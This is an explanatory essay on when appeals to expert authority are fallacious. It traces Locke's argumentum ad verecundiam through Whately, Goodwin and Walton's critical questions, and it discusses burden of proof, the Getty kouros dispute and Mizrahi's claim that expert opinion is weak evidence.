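# The argument from authority: when citing an expert is a fallacy and when it is a good reason

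## What did Locke mean by argumentum ad verecundiam, and when did it become a fallacy?

An argument from authority supports a claim by citing the opinion of a person, body or text that people regard as an authority. An example is "Jupiter is farther from the sun than Mars, because astronomers say so." In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke gave a form of this argument the Latin name argumentum ad verecundiam. Logic textbooks later listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, but in recent decades scholars of argument, notably Douglas Walton, have defended many appeals to experts as reasonable.

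The Jupiter argument is not deductively valid. An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and astronomers can say something false, as experts in other fields have. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes, and textbooks repeated the figure until the 1950s, when better counts showed there were 23. A student who wrote "24 pairs" in 1940 because the specialists said so went from a true premise to a false conclusion. Adding the premise that specialists never err would make the argument valid, but that premise is false. Logic teachers therefore often class the argument as inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable at best, as Lander University's *Ad Verecundiam (Argument from Authority) Explained with Examples* does.

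Yet nobody can do without such arguments. Hardly anyone, for example, has measured the orbit of Jupiter. Hansen (2006) observes in *Whately on Arguments Involving Authority* that as science has grown more specialised, most of what each of us knows of it has come from people who know it better. This is true of scientists too, since a physicist takes the chromosome count on trust.

An argument can be worth accepting without being valid. A defeasible argument is acceptable for now, but new information could give us reason to reject it. Adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid, but the appeal to the astronomer fails if we learn that she was drunk or was repeating what her astrologer had told her.

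"Fallacy" has two senses in this literature. The first is an argument that seems good but is not. Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) gave the traditional version, an argument that "seems to be valid but is not so", which Oklahoma State University still quotes in its teaching material. The second is a move that unfairly blocks a discussion. If "valid" in Hamblin's definition means deductively valid, then any argument from authority that someone mistakes for a proof is a fallacy, and so is any weather forecast mistaken for one.

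### Locke's four sorts of argument

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, near the end of a chapter on reason (Book IV, chapter 17), Locke lists four sorts of argument that people use to win one another's assent or, failing that, to "silence their opposition".

The first argument Locke describes is the argumentum ad verecundiam, from the Latin verecundia, meaning modesty or a sense of shame. A speaker cites the opinions of men who have made a name through their talents, learning, eminence, power "or some other cause". Others think it immodest to question such men. They accuse anyone who does of pride, and they call it insolence to set one's own opinion against the ancients or "some learned doctor". The speaker expects to win by citing these names, and is "ready to style it impudence" if anyone holds out.

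In the argumentum ad ignorantiam, the speaker demands that his opponent either accept the proof offered or produce a better one. In the argumentum ad hominem, he presses the opponent with consequences of the opponent's own principles or concessions, though the phrase now usually suggests a personal attack. The argumentum ad judicium uses proofs drawn from "the foundations of knowledge or probability". Locke thought only this last kind "brings true instruction with it".

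Locke's objection to the first is that another man's opinion is not shown to be right because I, out of respect, will not contradict him. Suppose a junior doctor thinks a senior colleague has made the wrong diagnosis but keeps quiet out of respect. The junior doctor would have kept quiet whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so an onlooker can learn nothing about the patient from the silence, even though it looks like agreement.

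Locke is describing social pressure, and he does not use the word "fallacy" in the passage. *John Locke's Practice of Argumentation* (Longaker, 2014) reports two scholarly readings. Hamblin found that Locke classifies devices for producing assent without clearly condemning any of them. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two Dutch theorists of argument, credit Locke with inventing the category of "ad-fallacies" but admit that he never explicitly calls the arguments fallacious. Locke grants that modesty may "dispose" a person to receive the truth, but says modesty cannot supply that truth.

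Later readers have supplied the word "fallacious" for Locke, sometimes by inserting it into quotations. His list begins "The first is, to allege the opinions of men". Hansen adds "sort of argument" in square brackets after "first", while CNRS's *Modesty*, an encyclopaedia entry from the French national research centre, has "fallacious argument" in the brackets.

The same entry explains what goes wrong through three turns of a conversation. One person cites an authority, the other objects or wants to, and the first calls the objector arrogant. Citing the authority may be reasonable at first, but "The Master said it!" becomes fallacious when it is used to end the discussion. It is a fallacy in the sense that the accusation of arrogance, or the fear of it, unfairly blocks the objection. The entry puts most of the blame on the timid listener, which fits Locke's wording less well, since he also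 describes a speaker who is ready to accuse the listener of impudence.

### Testimony and opinion in the rest of Book IV

Locke thought another person's word could be a reason to believe something. Two chapters earlier, in *Of Probability*, he imagines someone who has never worked through the proof that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, but who assents when "a mathematician, a man of credit" affirms the conclusion. Locke counts this as assent on probable grounds, because the mathematician is usually truthful and does not tend to assert more than he knows.

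In this chapter, Locke bases probability on one's own experience and the testimony of others about theirs. He says that anyone weighing testimony should consider the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's purpose if the testimony comes from a book, the consistency of the account, and any testimony against it. Even good testimony can fail to persuade, as in Locke's story of a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes froze hard enough to bear an elephant. The king, who had believed him until then, concluded that he was lying.

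But a few lines later Locke says that the opinion of others is "no true ground of probability", and that if it were, men would have reason to be "Protestants in England, and Lutherans in Sweden". In chapter 20 he names authority as the last of four "wrong measures of probability" and blames it for more ignorance and error than the other three together. By authority he means here the received opinions of one's friends, party or country, and he thinks it would be easier to justify choosing opinions by tossing a coin than adopting them on this basis.

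These passages are consistent if testimony and opinion are different things. A witness vouches for what he has observed or knows, while an opinion is whatever a person or a nation happens to believe. Being born in Sweden explains a Swede's Lutheranism whether or not Luther was right, so the Swede's belief, like the junior doctor's silence, doesn't show that the view is true.

It is harder to say whether an expert's judgment is testimony or opinion. The mathematician counts as a witness because he has worked through the proof. But in chapter 16 Locke holds that nobody can testify about matters beyond the senses, such as how a magnet attracts iron, and that analogy is the only guide there. By that rule, a modern physicist explaining magnetism offers opinion rather than testimony, and the same is true of much of modern expertise.

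Hansen concludes that, for Locke, arguments from authority fall outside the argumentum ad judicium, but this seems too strong. Locke defines the argumentum ad judicium as using proofs from any foundation of knowledge or probability, and he lists testimony as a ground of probability. By his own definitions, then, a careful appeal to the mathematician's word is a good argument.

### From Whately to the textbooks

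The English logician and churchman Richard Whately then separated two meanings of "authority" in the appendix to his *Elements of Logic* (1826), as Hansen recounts. The first is a claim to deference. An editor relies on it when correcting a line on the authority of an ancient manuscript, as does a writer who cites a historian for a fact. It comes in every degree, from infallibility down to "the faintest presumption". The second is a claim to obedience, such as a magistrate has. It has no degrees, because in any given instance the magistrate either has a right to obedience or doesn't. Someone who believes a factual claim because a person in office made it has confused the two.

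In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) Whately went further. He held that there is a presumption, "and a fair one", in favour of the most eminent people in a field on questions that belong to it, such as physicians on medicine. The presumption stands until someone brings sufficient reason against it. In Hansen's reconstruction, if B is an authority in a field, B says that p, and p belongs to that field, then presumably p. Whately thus described a defeasible argument from expertise well over a century before the modern literature.

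Whately also saw two ways in which the presumption can fail. Eminent people tend to resent discoveries that would displace what they have long taught, and they favour whatever gives them the most room to show their skill. He gave no method for deciding when these suspicions outweigh the presumption. Hansen finds the result perplexing, since the burden of proof seems always to return to the learned.

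Whately discussed the argumentum ad verecundiam separately, in the *Logic* (1826), and said it could be a fallacy. In Hansen's reconstruction, the argument is that you revere X, X holds that p, and you must be consistent, so you are bound to admit that p. Whately thought this fair if the speaker used it openly, against someone who would not follow a direct argument. It became a fallacy only when the speaker pretended to have proved p itself, despite having shown only that this opponent was committed to it.

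The label spread during the twentieth century. Hansen notes that teachers have long presented Locke's argument as the prototype of the argument from authority in general. Logic textbooks covered the subject in their chapters on fallacies, which Hamblin attacked in 1970 "as debased, worn-out and as dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined" (quoted in Lander University's *Introduction to Logic*). He complained that the standard treatment was bound to tradition and had almost no connection to the rest of modern logic. In *Textbook treatments of fallacies* (2023), David Hitchcock examined six introductory textbooks, each in its tenth edition or later, and concluded that the treatment had "not much" improved.

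Appeals to authority had defenders long before Walton rehabilitated them in the 1990s. Whately defended them in the 1820s, and Hamblin remarked that the argument from authority had appeared in lists of valid forms as often as in lists of fallacies. In 1982 the sixth edition of Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, a standard American textbook, described the method as "in many cases perfectly legitimate". Copi kept the name argumentum ad verecundiam for appeals to authorities on matters outside their own field.

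Copi is only one author, and other textbooks may have been cruder, but his wording suggests a better complaint against the tradition. Readers of that passage learn to ask whether an expert is speaking within the right field, but get little help with an expert who is in the right field and is biased or at odds with colleagues. Walton's critical questions would later address such cases. By Copi's time, the label had also changed its meaning, from putting pressure on a doubter, as Locke used it, to citing the wrong expert.

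### Goodwin's three kinds of authority

In *Forms of Authority and the Real Argumentum ad Verecundiam*, Goodwin (1997) argues that these are different arguments. She starts from the familiar contrast between a commander's authority and an expert's, and asks what separates them.

Two ways of distinguishing a commander's authority from an expert's have counterexamples. The first is that commanders issue orders and experts state facts. But a car mechanic who says "twist this" gives an order based on expertise, and the Catholic Church at times requires belief in a statement of doctrine, which is closer to command. The second is that a commander's authority comes from a social role and an expert's from knowledge. But experts hold a social role too. A patient who follows a doctor's instructions escapes blame if things go badly, much as a soldier who follows orders does.

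Goodwin bases her test on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who recommended learning how things normally work by studying how they fail. She asks what people call someone who does not follow the authority.

| Kind of authority | Example of not following it | Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | A driver ignores a police order to pull over | Disobedience | Punishment or coercion |
| Expertise | A patient does not take the prescribed pills | Imprudence | The matter turns out badly by itself |
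| Dignity | Mark Antony defies the Roman Senate | Impudence | Public shame |

The test also separates the two kinds of authority when one person holds both. A student who hands in a handwritten history paper after the teacher asked for a typed one is disobedient, while a student who contradicts the teacher about a date is imprudent.

The idea of dignity comes from Locke's own words. The charges he lists are pride, insolence and impudence, not carelessness or disobeying an order. Goodwin finds the same idea in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which includes arguments from the judgment of people it would be shameful to oppose, such as a father or a teacher. In one of Aristotle's examples, Agesipolis consulted Zeus at Olympia and then asked Apollo at Delphi whether he agreed with Zeus, his father.

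Her main evidence is Roman. The Senate of the late Republic issued advisory opinions and could not pass laws or exercise executive power, but it was still the strongest political body in Rome. When Antony made war in defiance of it, Cicero called him shameless, arrogant and insolent. Goodwin sees a modern trace of this in the client who seems to agree with a lawyer, then goes home and does something else. The lawyer was offering expert advice, but the client took it as a matter of dignity and was ashamed to object.

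If Goodwin is right, the modern appeal to expert opinion goes by Locke's name but is a different argument from his. It rests on what the expert knows, so a person who ignores it is being unwise but insults nobody. Copi's fallacy, quoting an expert outside their field, is a defect in an appeal to expertise, and Goodwin advises against calling such defects ad verecundiam. She leaves open whether every appeal to dignity is fallacious.

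Hansen accepts the third category but reads Locke as more ambivalent, because talent and learning come first in Locke's list of the things that give a man his name. Hansen has a point about where the reputation comes from, but Goodwin has the better case on how it works in the argument, since every penalty Locke mentions is for disrespect. Both can be true of one citation, because a person can earn a name through learning and a speaker can then use that name to silence people who have never checked the learning. A listener can often tell whether the speaker is relying on expertise or on deference by asking why the person cited should know. A speaker who answers with training, evidence or past results is treating the matter as one of expertise, while one who rebukes the listener for asking is using the argument that Locke described.

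## How does Walton's scheme separate good appeals to experts from bad ones?

The test in Copi's textbook, whether an expert is speaking within the right field, catches only one of the ways an appeal to expert opinion can go wrong. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton wanted a method that would catch the others without condemning every such appeal. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Walton (1997) offered one with two parts. The first is an argumentation scheme, a template of premises and conclusion for a common type of everyday argument. The second is a set of critical questions, standard questions that test whether a particular argument of that type holds up. Walton and Reed (2002), in *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions*, trace this pairing to Arthur Hastings's doctoral thesis of 1963.

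### The scheme in 1989 and 2008

Walton first published the scheme in 1989. The version now in common use comes from a 2008 book he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno.

| Part | 1989 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | E is an expert in domain D | Source E is an expert in subject domain S containing proposition A |
| Field | A is within D | (now part of the first premise) |
| Assertion | E asserts that A is known to be true | E asserts that proposition A is true (false) |
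| Conclusion | A may plausibly be taken to be true | A is true (false) |

In the Jupiter example, E is the astronomer, the domain is astronomy, and A is the claim that Jupiter is farther from the sun than Mars.

In *On a razor's edge*, Walton (2014) mentions only one difference between the 1989 and 2008 versions, that the field premise is no longer separate. But the conclusion also became stronger. A reader who saw only the 2008 wording might think that whatever an expert says is true, which Walton rules out by insisting that the scheme is defeasible. The 1989 wording seems safer because it puts the caution in the conclusion itself.

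Walton and Reed also stated the rule that connects the premises to the conclusion: if an expert in the right domain asserts A, then A may plausibly be taken to be true. With that rule added, the argument has the form of modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), which is normally valid. But the "if" in this rule allows exceptions, as in "if it is a bird, it can fly", so they call the pattern defeasible modus ponens. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who considers appeals to experts weak, uses a shorter form, "Expert E says that A, therefore A". Walton replies that this form leaves out the things a listener ought to check.

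### The six critical questions

In 1989 Walton asked whether the source was an expert or a celebrity, how authoritative the expert was, and whether the opinion fell within the expert's field. He also asked whether other experts disagreed, whether the opinion fitted the objective evidence, and whether the person citing the opinion had interpreted it correctly. None of these questions concerned honesty or bias. The 1997 list, which the 2008 book repeats, merges the first two questions and adds one on trustworthiness.

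| Question | Wording | An everyday failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | An advertisement for vitamins cites an actor who plays a surgeon on television |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | A family physician vouches for a way to produce nuclear fusion at room temperature |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | A newspaper reports a cure for cancer, but the researcher said only that a drug shrank tumours in mice |
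| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | The chairman of a tobacco company testifies that smoking is not addictive |
| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | A man quotes the one dentist he could find who advises against brushing |
| Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | A surveyor declares a house free of damp without having visited it |

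The physician and the tobacco chairman come from a logic textbook by Patrick Hurley, and the chairman was a real person, James W. Johnston of R. J. Reynolds, who testified before the US Congress. Hurley objected that Johnston had a clear motive to lie, because government regulation could have put his company out of business. Walton and Reed add that the head of a tobacco company presumably knows how to make cigarettes but need not know anything about addiction, so an appeal to Johnston would also fail the field question.

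Trustworthiness has three sub-questions: whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious. Bias is a failure to represent both sides of an issue in a balanced way. It is not always a fault, since we expect a defence lawyer to argue one side. Honesty means telling the truth as one sees it, and conscientiousness means taking care to collect enough information. If a surveyor with no stake in the sale sincerely reports that a house is dry without having checked the cellar, the surveyor is unbiased and honest but not conscientious. *On a razor's edge* lists these three under expertise instead. They fit better under trustworthiness, because a skilled expert who lies is unreliable for a different reason than an honest person who lacks skill.

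Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, give the fullest list, with 21 sub-questions under the six headings. For example, the field question includes whether the field is a genuine area of knowledge, which would rule out an appeal to an eminent astrologer. The opinion question includes whether the person quoting the expert left out important qualifications.

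Many of these sub-questions resemble tests that American courts use. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable. It suggested asking whether the theory can be tested, how often the technique errs, whether the work has been peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Godden and Walton match testability to the question about backup evidence, peer review to the one about expertise, and acceptance to the one about consistency. They name no counterpart for the error rate, although it is one of the first things a layperson would want to know.

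The Court added in 1999 that these tests need not all apply to every expert. One of its examples was a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff, a skill that comes purely from experience. Godden and Walton likewise hold that critical questions need not all apply to every expert. A person who cites the perfume tester can answer a demand for peer-reviewed publications by showing that publications are irrelevant to this skill.

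### Who has to prove what

Suppose Anna tells Ben that their chimney is unsafe because a structural engineer said so. Anna is the proponent, the person making the argument. If her premises hold, they create a presumption that the chimney is unsafe, and Ben must accept it for now or object. He asks what the engineer based her opinion on. His question suspends the presumption and shifts the burden of proof to Anna, who must supply evidence or give way. If she produces an inspection report, the presumption returns, and Ben must ask another question, bring his own evidence or accept the conclusion. If she has no answer, the appeal fails, though Ben has not shown that the chimney is safe.

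It is hard to say how much asking a question, without evidence to back it, should weaken an appeal to an expert. If asking were always enough, Ben could suspend any expert's opinion just by reading out the six questions and the 21 sub-questions. But if Ben always needed evidence, Anna could cite an engineer who had not seen the chimney, and Ben, who knows less about the chimney than either of them, would have to prove that the opinion was baseless.

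In 2006 Godden and Walton held that a questioner has no burden of proof, so merely asking a critical question defeats the argument until the proponent answers. The philosopher Robert Pinto had argued nearly the opposite, that critical questions show a critic where to look for damaging evidence and that posing one has no force by itself.

A year later, in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, Godden and Walton (2007) took a position in between, distinguishing questions that probe from questions that object. If Ben only wants to know whether the engineer visited, "Yes, on Tuesday" is enough, and Ben must then show what is wrong with that answer. If he asks "Isn't she in the pay of the builders?", he is implying a claim, so he has to support it.

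They also consider when the questioning may stop. A defeasible argument can always be reopened, and passing all six questions doesn't make it sound, because the questions cover only the common failures. But a particular exchange ends when one side can't meet its burden of proof, and Ben can't keep it open just by repeating himself.

The problem became more pressing when researchers tried to put the scheme into software. In 2001 Reed asked Walton whether critical questions could appear as statements in an argument diagram. Walton replied that he could not see how, since some questions defeat an argument merely by being asked and others do so only with evidence behind them. The solution came with the Carneades Argumentation System, a program by Thomas Gordon whose theory Walton helped to develop. It assigns the burden separately for each question, by turning the questions into three kinds of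 premise:

- **Ordinary premises.** E is an expert in the domain, A belongs to that domain, and E asserts A. The argument works only if the audience accepts all three.
- **Assumption.** E's assertion rests on evidence. If the questioner asks for that evidence, the proponent must supply some or the argument fails.
- **Exceptions.** E is personally unreliable, or A conflicts with what other experts assert. The questioner must bring evidence for either of these.

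Under these rules, Ben can demand the inspection report without giving a reason. If he asks whether the engineer is honest, Anna may simply reply that the engineer is, unless he has evidence otherwise.

This division is sensible for evidence and honesty. We expect experts to have grounds for what they say, and it would be unfair to let a bare insinuation discredit them. The rule for disagreement among experts is harder to defend. If a proponent consulted ten engineers and quoted the only one who agreed with her, she knows about the other nine and Ben doesn't, yet under Carneades he has to find them.

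### Rebutters and undercutters

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of evidence against an argument. A rebutter is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutter is a reason to think that the premises don't support the conclusion, which may still be true.

In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Then you learn that a red light is shining on it. A white object would look red in that light too, so the object's appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red, though it may still be. The information about the light is an undercutter, whereas a receipt showing that someone bought the object as white would be a rebutter.

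Proof that Anna's engineer earns a commission on chimney repairs undercuts the appeal to the engineer's opinion. A second engineer's finding that the chimney is sound rebuts it. Godden and Walton point out that disagreement can do both. If most engineers reject the first engineer's view, their opinion supports the opposite conclusion and gives us a reason to doubt her reliability.

When two experts contradict each other and the audience accepts the premises of both arguments, Carneades accepts neither conclusion. In Walton's illustration, Bob asserts A and Bill denies it. Merely calling Bill untrustworthy would not break the tie, but the questioner shows that Bill has lied in the past, which undercuts the appeal to Bill, so Bob's opinion prevails.

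### The case of the Getty kouros

Real experts are seldom so easy to rule out. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum in California paid seven million dollars for a kouros, a statue of a standing nude youth in the ancient Greek style. Many experts came to doubt that it was ancient, and the museum's label read "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery". *On a razor's edge* tests the scheme on this dispute.

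Stanley Margolis, a geology professor at the University of California at Davis, found that magnesium had leached out of the statue's dolomite surface. He concluded that this must have taken many centuries and that a forger could not have duplicated the statue. In the scheme, E is Margolis, the domain is geology, and A is the claim that the surface took centuries to form.

Margolis's expertise is not in doubt, and the ageing of stone is a matter for geology. As backup evidence, a proponent could cite his analysis of the surface, which he described in *Scientific American* in 1989. Walton reports no accusation of bias or dishonesty, so the exception for unreliability does not apply. The opinion question needs more care because Margolis was an authority on how the surface had formed, and concluding from this that the statue is genuine requires the further premise that nobody knew a faster way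 to produce such a surface.

The appeal proved weak on consistency with other experts. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same kind of change in a laboratory, and Margolis's own findings confirmed her result. Her work rebuts the claim that only centuries of ageing could produce such a surface. This removes a reason for believing that the statue is ancient without showing that it isn't, much as the red light removes the reason for thinking the object red. Nobody had to decide which of the two was the better scientist, because Kastner could show the process at work.

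There was other evidence on both sides. The geologist Norman Herz had determined, with 90% probability, that the marble came from the Greek island of Thasos. But the statue's papers included a letter dated 1952 with a postcode that did not exist until 1972.

Whether such evidence is enough depends on the standard of proof. In Carneades, the audience gives each argument a weight. Under the preponderance standard, the strongest argument for a claim must outweigh the strongest argument against it. The "clear and convincing" standard also requires the strongest supporting argument to weigh more than a threshold α and to outweigh the strongest opposing argument by more than a threshold β. Proof beyond reasonable doubt further requires the strongest opposing argument to weigh less than a threshold γ.

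Suppose, using invented numbers, that before Kastner's experiment an audience gave the geology a weight of 0.7 and the false postcode 0.5, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.3. The claim that the statue is genuine meets the preponderance standard, since 0.7 is more than 0.5, but not the clear and convincing standard, because the lead of 0.2 is less than β. Walton thinks that authenticating a statue calls for a high standard because forgers are so clever, and that the weak paper trail alone kept the kouros from meeting it.

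Each standard depends only on the strongest argument on each side, so two geologists who agree count for no more than the one with the stronger argument. Walton concedes that Carneades does not yet solve the problem of adding up separate arguments. The audience also sets the weights, so the program can work out what follows if people give an expert's word a weight of 0.7, but it can't determine whether they should give it that weight.

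### Wagemans's reconstruction

The Dutch argumentation theorist Jean Wagemans objects instead that Walton's questions do not fit the scheme neatly. "How credible is E?" calls for an answer in degrees, so it is unclear what counts as passing. The backup question, as worded, is only about whether evidence exists, not how good it is.

Wagemans works in pragma-dialectics, the school of van Eemeren and Grootendorst, which treats argument as a discussion under rules. He starts from one reason, that expert E asserts the opinion, and one linking rule, that an expert's assertion is a sign that an opinion is true or acceptable. He then turns Walton's questions into claims that support either the reason or the rule. The claims that E is an expert in the field and that a source proves E said it support the reason. The claims that E is reliable, can give further evidence and agrees with other experts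 support the rule.

This makes it easier to see which part of an argument an objection challenges. If Anna misquoted the engineer, the reason is false. If the engineer was paid to find faults, the reason is still true but no longer supports the conclusion. Carneades is more useful for deciding whether Anna or Ben has to provide the evidence.

### When an appeal becomes a fallacy

An appeal that fails a critical question may simply be a mistake, like forgetting to name the expert. Walton reserves his most serious charge for treating an expert's word as beyond all question, or exploiting people's deference to experts to stop them from asking questions. If Anna answers Ben's request for the inspection report with "Are you an engineer? Then be quiet", she commits the fallacy by unfairly blocking the discussion, much as Locke's speaker does.

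In a leading example from Walton's 1997 book, as Walton and Reed retell it, the parents of a sick child tried to ask how they could help. The physicians dismissed what they said as "anecdotal", which implied that the parents had no right to discuss medical treatment.

Walton and Koszowy (2014), in *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy*, explore Walton's explanation that such tactics work because people confuse the authority of knowledge with the authority of office, a contrast Goodwin also draws. For example, a doctor who recommends a drug may also have the power to revoke an elderly patient's driving licence, and a patient who confuses the two roles may think it improper to question the prescription. Walton and Koszowy admit that this confusion does not fully explain the fallacy and suggest that excessive deference may account for much of it.

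Taeda Jovicic, in a doctoral dissertation at Uppsala University, raised a difficulty for this criterion. An arrogant speaker might refuse to take questions from a lay audience but have evidence so strong that specialists would accept the argument without needing to ask any. The speaker commits a fallacy by Walton's criterion, but the argument is good. Walton and Reed thought it might be too early to say how to solve this problem.

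Distinguishing the two senses of "fallacy" resolves much of the puzzle. The speaker has treated his audience unfairly by blocking the discussion, but his argument may actually be good rather than only seem good. A patient whose surgeon refuses to answer questions has good reason to complain, but a second surgeon may well confirm the diagnosis.

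## How much should an expert's word raise our confidence?

A listener who has asked all six of Walton's questions about an expert, and had good answers, still has to decide how far to believe the claim. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, holds that the expert's word should count for almost nothing. The argument has two premises:

1. An appeal to an expert's opinion is weak unless the expert's saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true.
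2. Research on expert performance shows that the expert's saying it does not make it significantly more likely.

If both are true, such appeals are weak, by which Mizrahi means that their premises, even when true, give the conclusion little or no support. This is harsher than calling them defeasible, since a good defeasible argument does support its conclusion. Mizrahi counts any argument this weak as a fallacy, so he calls appeals to expert opinion fallacious.

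To support the first premise, Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that is right 55% of the time. The second premise depends on the research findings.

### What the studies tested

Mizrahi collected other people's results, and Mizrahi (2016), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, added several more. These are the main ones, as Mizrahi reports them:

| Experts | Task | Result | Compared with |
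|---|---|---|---|
| Academics, economists, policymakers and journalists | Predicting events | Only slightly better | Chance |
| Clinical psychologists | Giving therapy | No better | Non-experts |
| Attending physicians | Predicting what end-of-life care elderly patients would want | No better | Interns |
| Experienced evaluators | Judging candidates for medical internships | No better | Non-experts |
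| Professional tax preparers | Completing tax returns | More errors | Non-professionals |
| People skilled at tasks such as assembling a LEGO set | Predicting how novices would perform | Worse | Non-experts |
| Clinical neuropsychologists | Spotting adolescents who were faking brain damage | Failed | Nobody |
| Physicians | Diagnosis | 1 in 12 wrong enough to risk significant harm | Nobody |

Only the first row compares experts with chance. It comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost two decades collecting forecasts from 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics. Most of his questions offered three outcomes, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. Tetlock wrote that most of these experts did no better than "a dart-throwing chimpanzee".

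The other rows are weaker evidence. If 1 in 12 diagnoses is dangerously wrong, patients should worry, but doctors are still doing much better than guessing. Interns are doctors too, so a tie between interns and senior physicians may mean that both predict well. Someone who assembles LEGO sets quickly is an expert on LEGO but not on beginners.

Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, points out that doing no better than a non-expert is different from doing no better than chance. Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, replies that novices can only guess and that a guess has an even chance of being right, so an expert who only matches a novice is matching chance. Both claims are false. People who fill in their own tax returns, for example, read the form rather than guess. A guess has an even chance only when there are two equally likely answers. Someone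 who guesses the month of a stranger's birthday is right about one time in twelve.

Mizrahi also argues that we can do better than expert judgment by using decision procedures, fixed series of steps that end in a verdict. Emergency staff at Cook County Hospital in Chicago diagnosed heart attacks with about 75% accuracy when they relied on their own judgment and 95% when they followed a procedure. This is a good reason for hospitals to use the procedure, but it doesn't support the second premise much, because 75% is well above the bad watch's 55%. Also, a cardiologist developed the procedure, so the staff who followed it were still relying on an expert.

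### Which replies succeed

Replying that people who do no better than chance are not experts doesn't help a listener, who meets people with titles and has to work out which of them know what they are talking about. Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, tries this reply, borrowing the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an authority as someone who knows more about a subject than almost anybody else. But Seidel admits that it protects expertise from any possible evidence against it. Mizrahi compares it to saying that "no true Scotsman" does some shameful thing, and then denying that anyone who does it is a true Scotsman. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, adds that the reply is circular, since it amounts to saying that we should believe experts because they are the people we should believe.

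Seidel's stronger point is that experts make many kinds of claims. A forecast is risky because it goes beyond what anyone knows, whereas a historian who gives the date of a battle is reporting an established fact. Mizrahi answers that some of the studies concern decisions and diagnoses rather than forecasts. That is true, but these are also hard judgments about single cases. None of the studies in the table tested experts on established facts in their field, such as astronomers on the order of the planets.

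Seidel also suspects that prediction is unusually hard in politics, economics, medicine and psychology, because so many factors interact. Mizrahi replies that Seidel has to show this, since Walton's scheme applies to any expert. But the burden of proof seems to lie with Mizrahi, because anyone who generalises from a sample has to give some reason to think the sample is typical.

How much an expert's word should raise our confidence depends on what we already know. Seidel suggested, without data, that a football coach would predict matches better than a coin toss. Hinton checked the record of Mark Lawrenson, a former player who predicted English results for the BBC and competed each week against a celebrity guest. In the 2014/15 season Lawrenson won 17 of these contests, drew 4 and lost 17. Hinton rightly takes this as a warning against trusting experts on reputation, but he also grants that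 anyone who knows the league table will beat a coin toss. Lawrenson's opinion is therefore worth little to a keen fan but a good deal to someone who has never watched a match.

Seidel's last objection is that Mizrahi's case undermines itself, because Mizrahi relies on experts for the evidence that experts are unreliable. Mizrahi replies by distinguishing trust in a person's judgment from trust that a professional has followed the proper procedures, such as assigning subjects at random. Botting finds this reply weak, because Mizrahi knows about the experiments only from the researchers' own reports. And if other experts who follow careful procedures are so often wrong, it is unclear why such procedures should make experts on expertise more reliable.

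Hinton's answer is that we can believe researchers about what they measured and doubt forecasters about the future without contradicting ourselves, and that anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed. But this only works if Mizrahi gives up his general claim. Hinton narrows it to a claim about the predictions of apparent experts. He thinks the evidence for this version is good, but calls it "far less controversial" and "rather uninteresting". It is still useful to know that someone can know a field very well and predict its future poorly.

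Botting's main objection is that appeals to experts should be "doubt-preserving", meaning that a listener should not hold a claim more firmly than the expert does. For example, an economist who says a recession is probably coming gives nobody a reason to believe it outright. Mizrahi complains that this confuses how strongly someone believes a claim with how well the evidence supports it. Botting is right that a listener who drops the word "probably" has misquoted the expert. But matching the expert's confidence is safe only if that confidence is justified. If a forecaster is right only 60% of the time when he says he is 90% sure, his listeners should be less sure than he is.

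Walton objects that Mizrahi's version of the argument skips the critical questions, but Mizrahi had already posed a dilemma about them. If the expert's claim rests on evidence, we accept it partly because of that evidence and can "cut the middleman". If it doesn't, the lack of evidence is a stronger reason to reject the claim than the expert's word is to accept it. Mizrahi argues the same way about agreement with other experts, so on his account we never accept a claim just because one expert makes it.

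Mizrahi's thesis is probably correct, but Walton could agree with it. Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, points out that Mizrahi's definition admits only opinions that have no evidence behind them and no agreement among other experts. This excludes every appeal that would pass Walton's questions, so the thesis amounts to saying that weak arguments from expert opinion are weak. It is also harder to do without the expert than Mizrahi suggests. A patient who learns that a scan shows a tumour usually has only the radiologist's word for what the grey patch is.

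### Putting numbers on an expert's word

"Significantly more likely" can mean more likely than not or much more likely than before, and Mizrahi's watch example shows how much these meanings differ. A watch face can show 720 different times to the minute. Suppose the watch is right 55% of the time and otherwise errs at random. Someone with no idea of the time would give any particular minute a 1 in 720 chance, or about 0.14%, and looking at the watch would raise the probability of the minute it shows to 55%. The reading is therefore strong evidence, and Botting would use such a watch to take an even-money bet, but it is too unreliable for catching a train.

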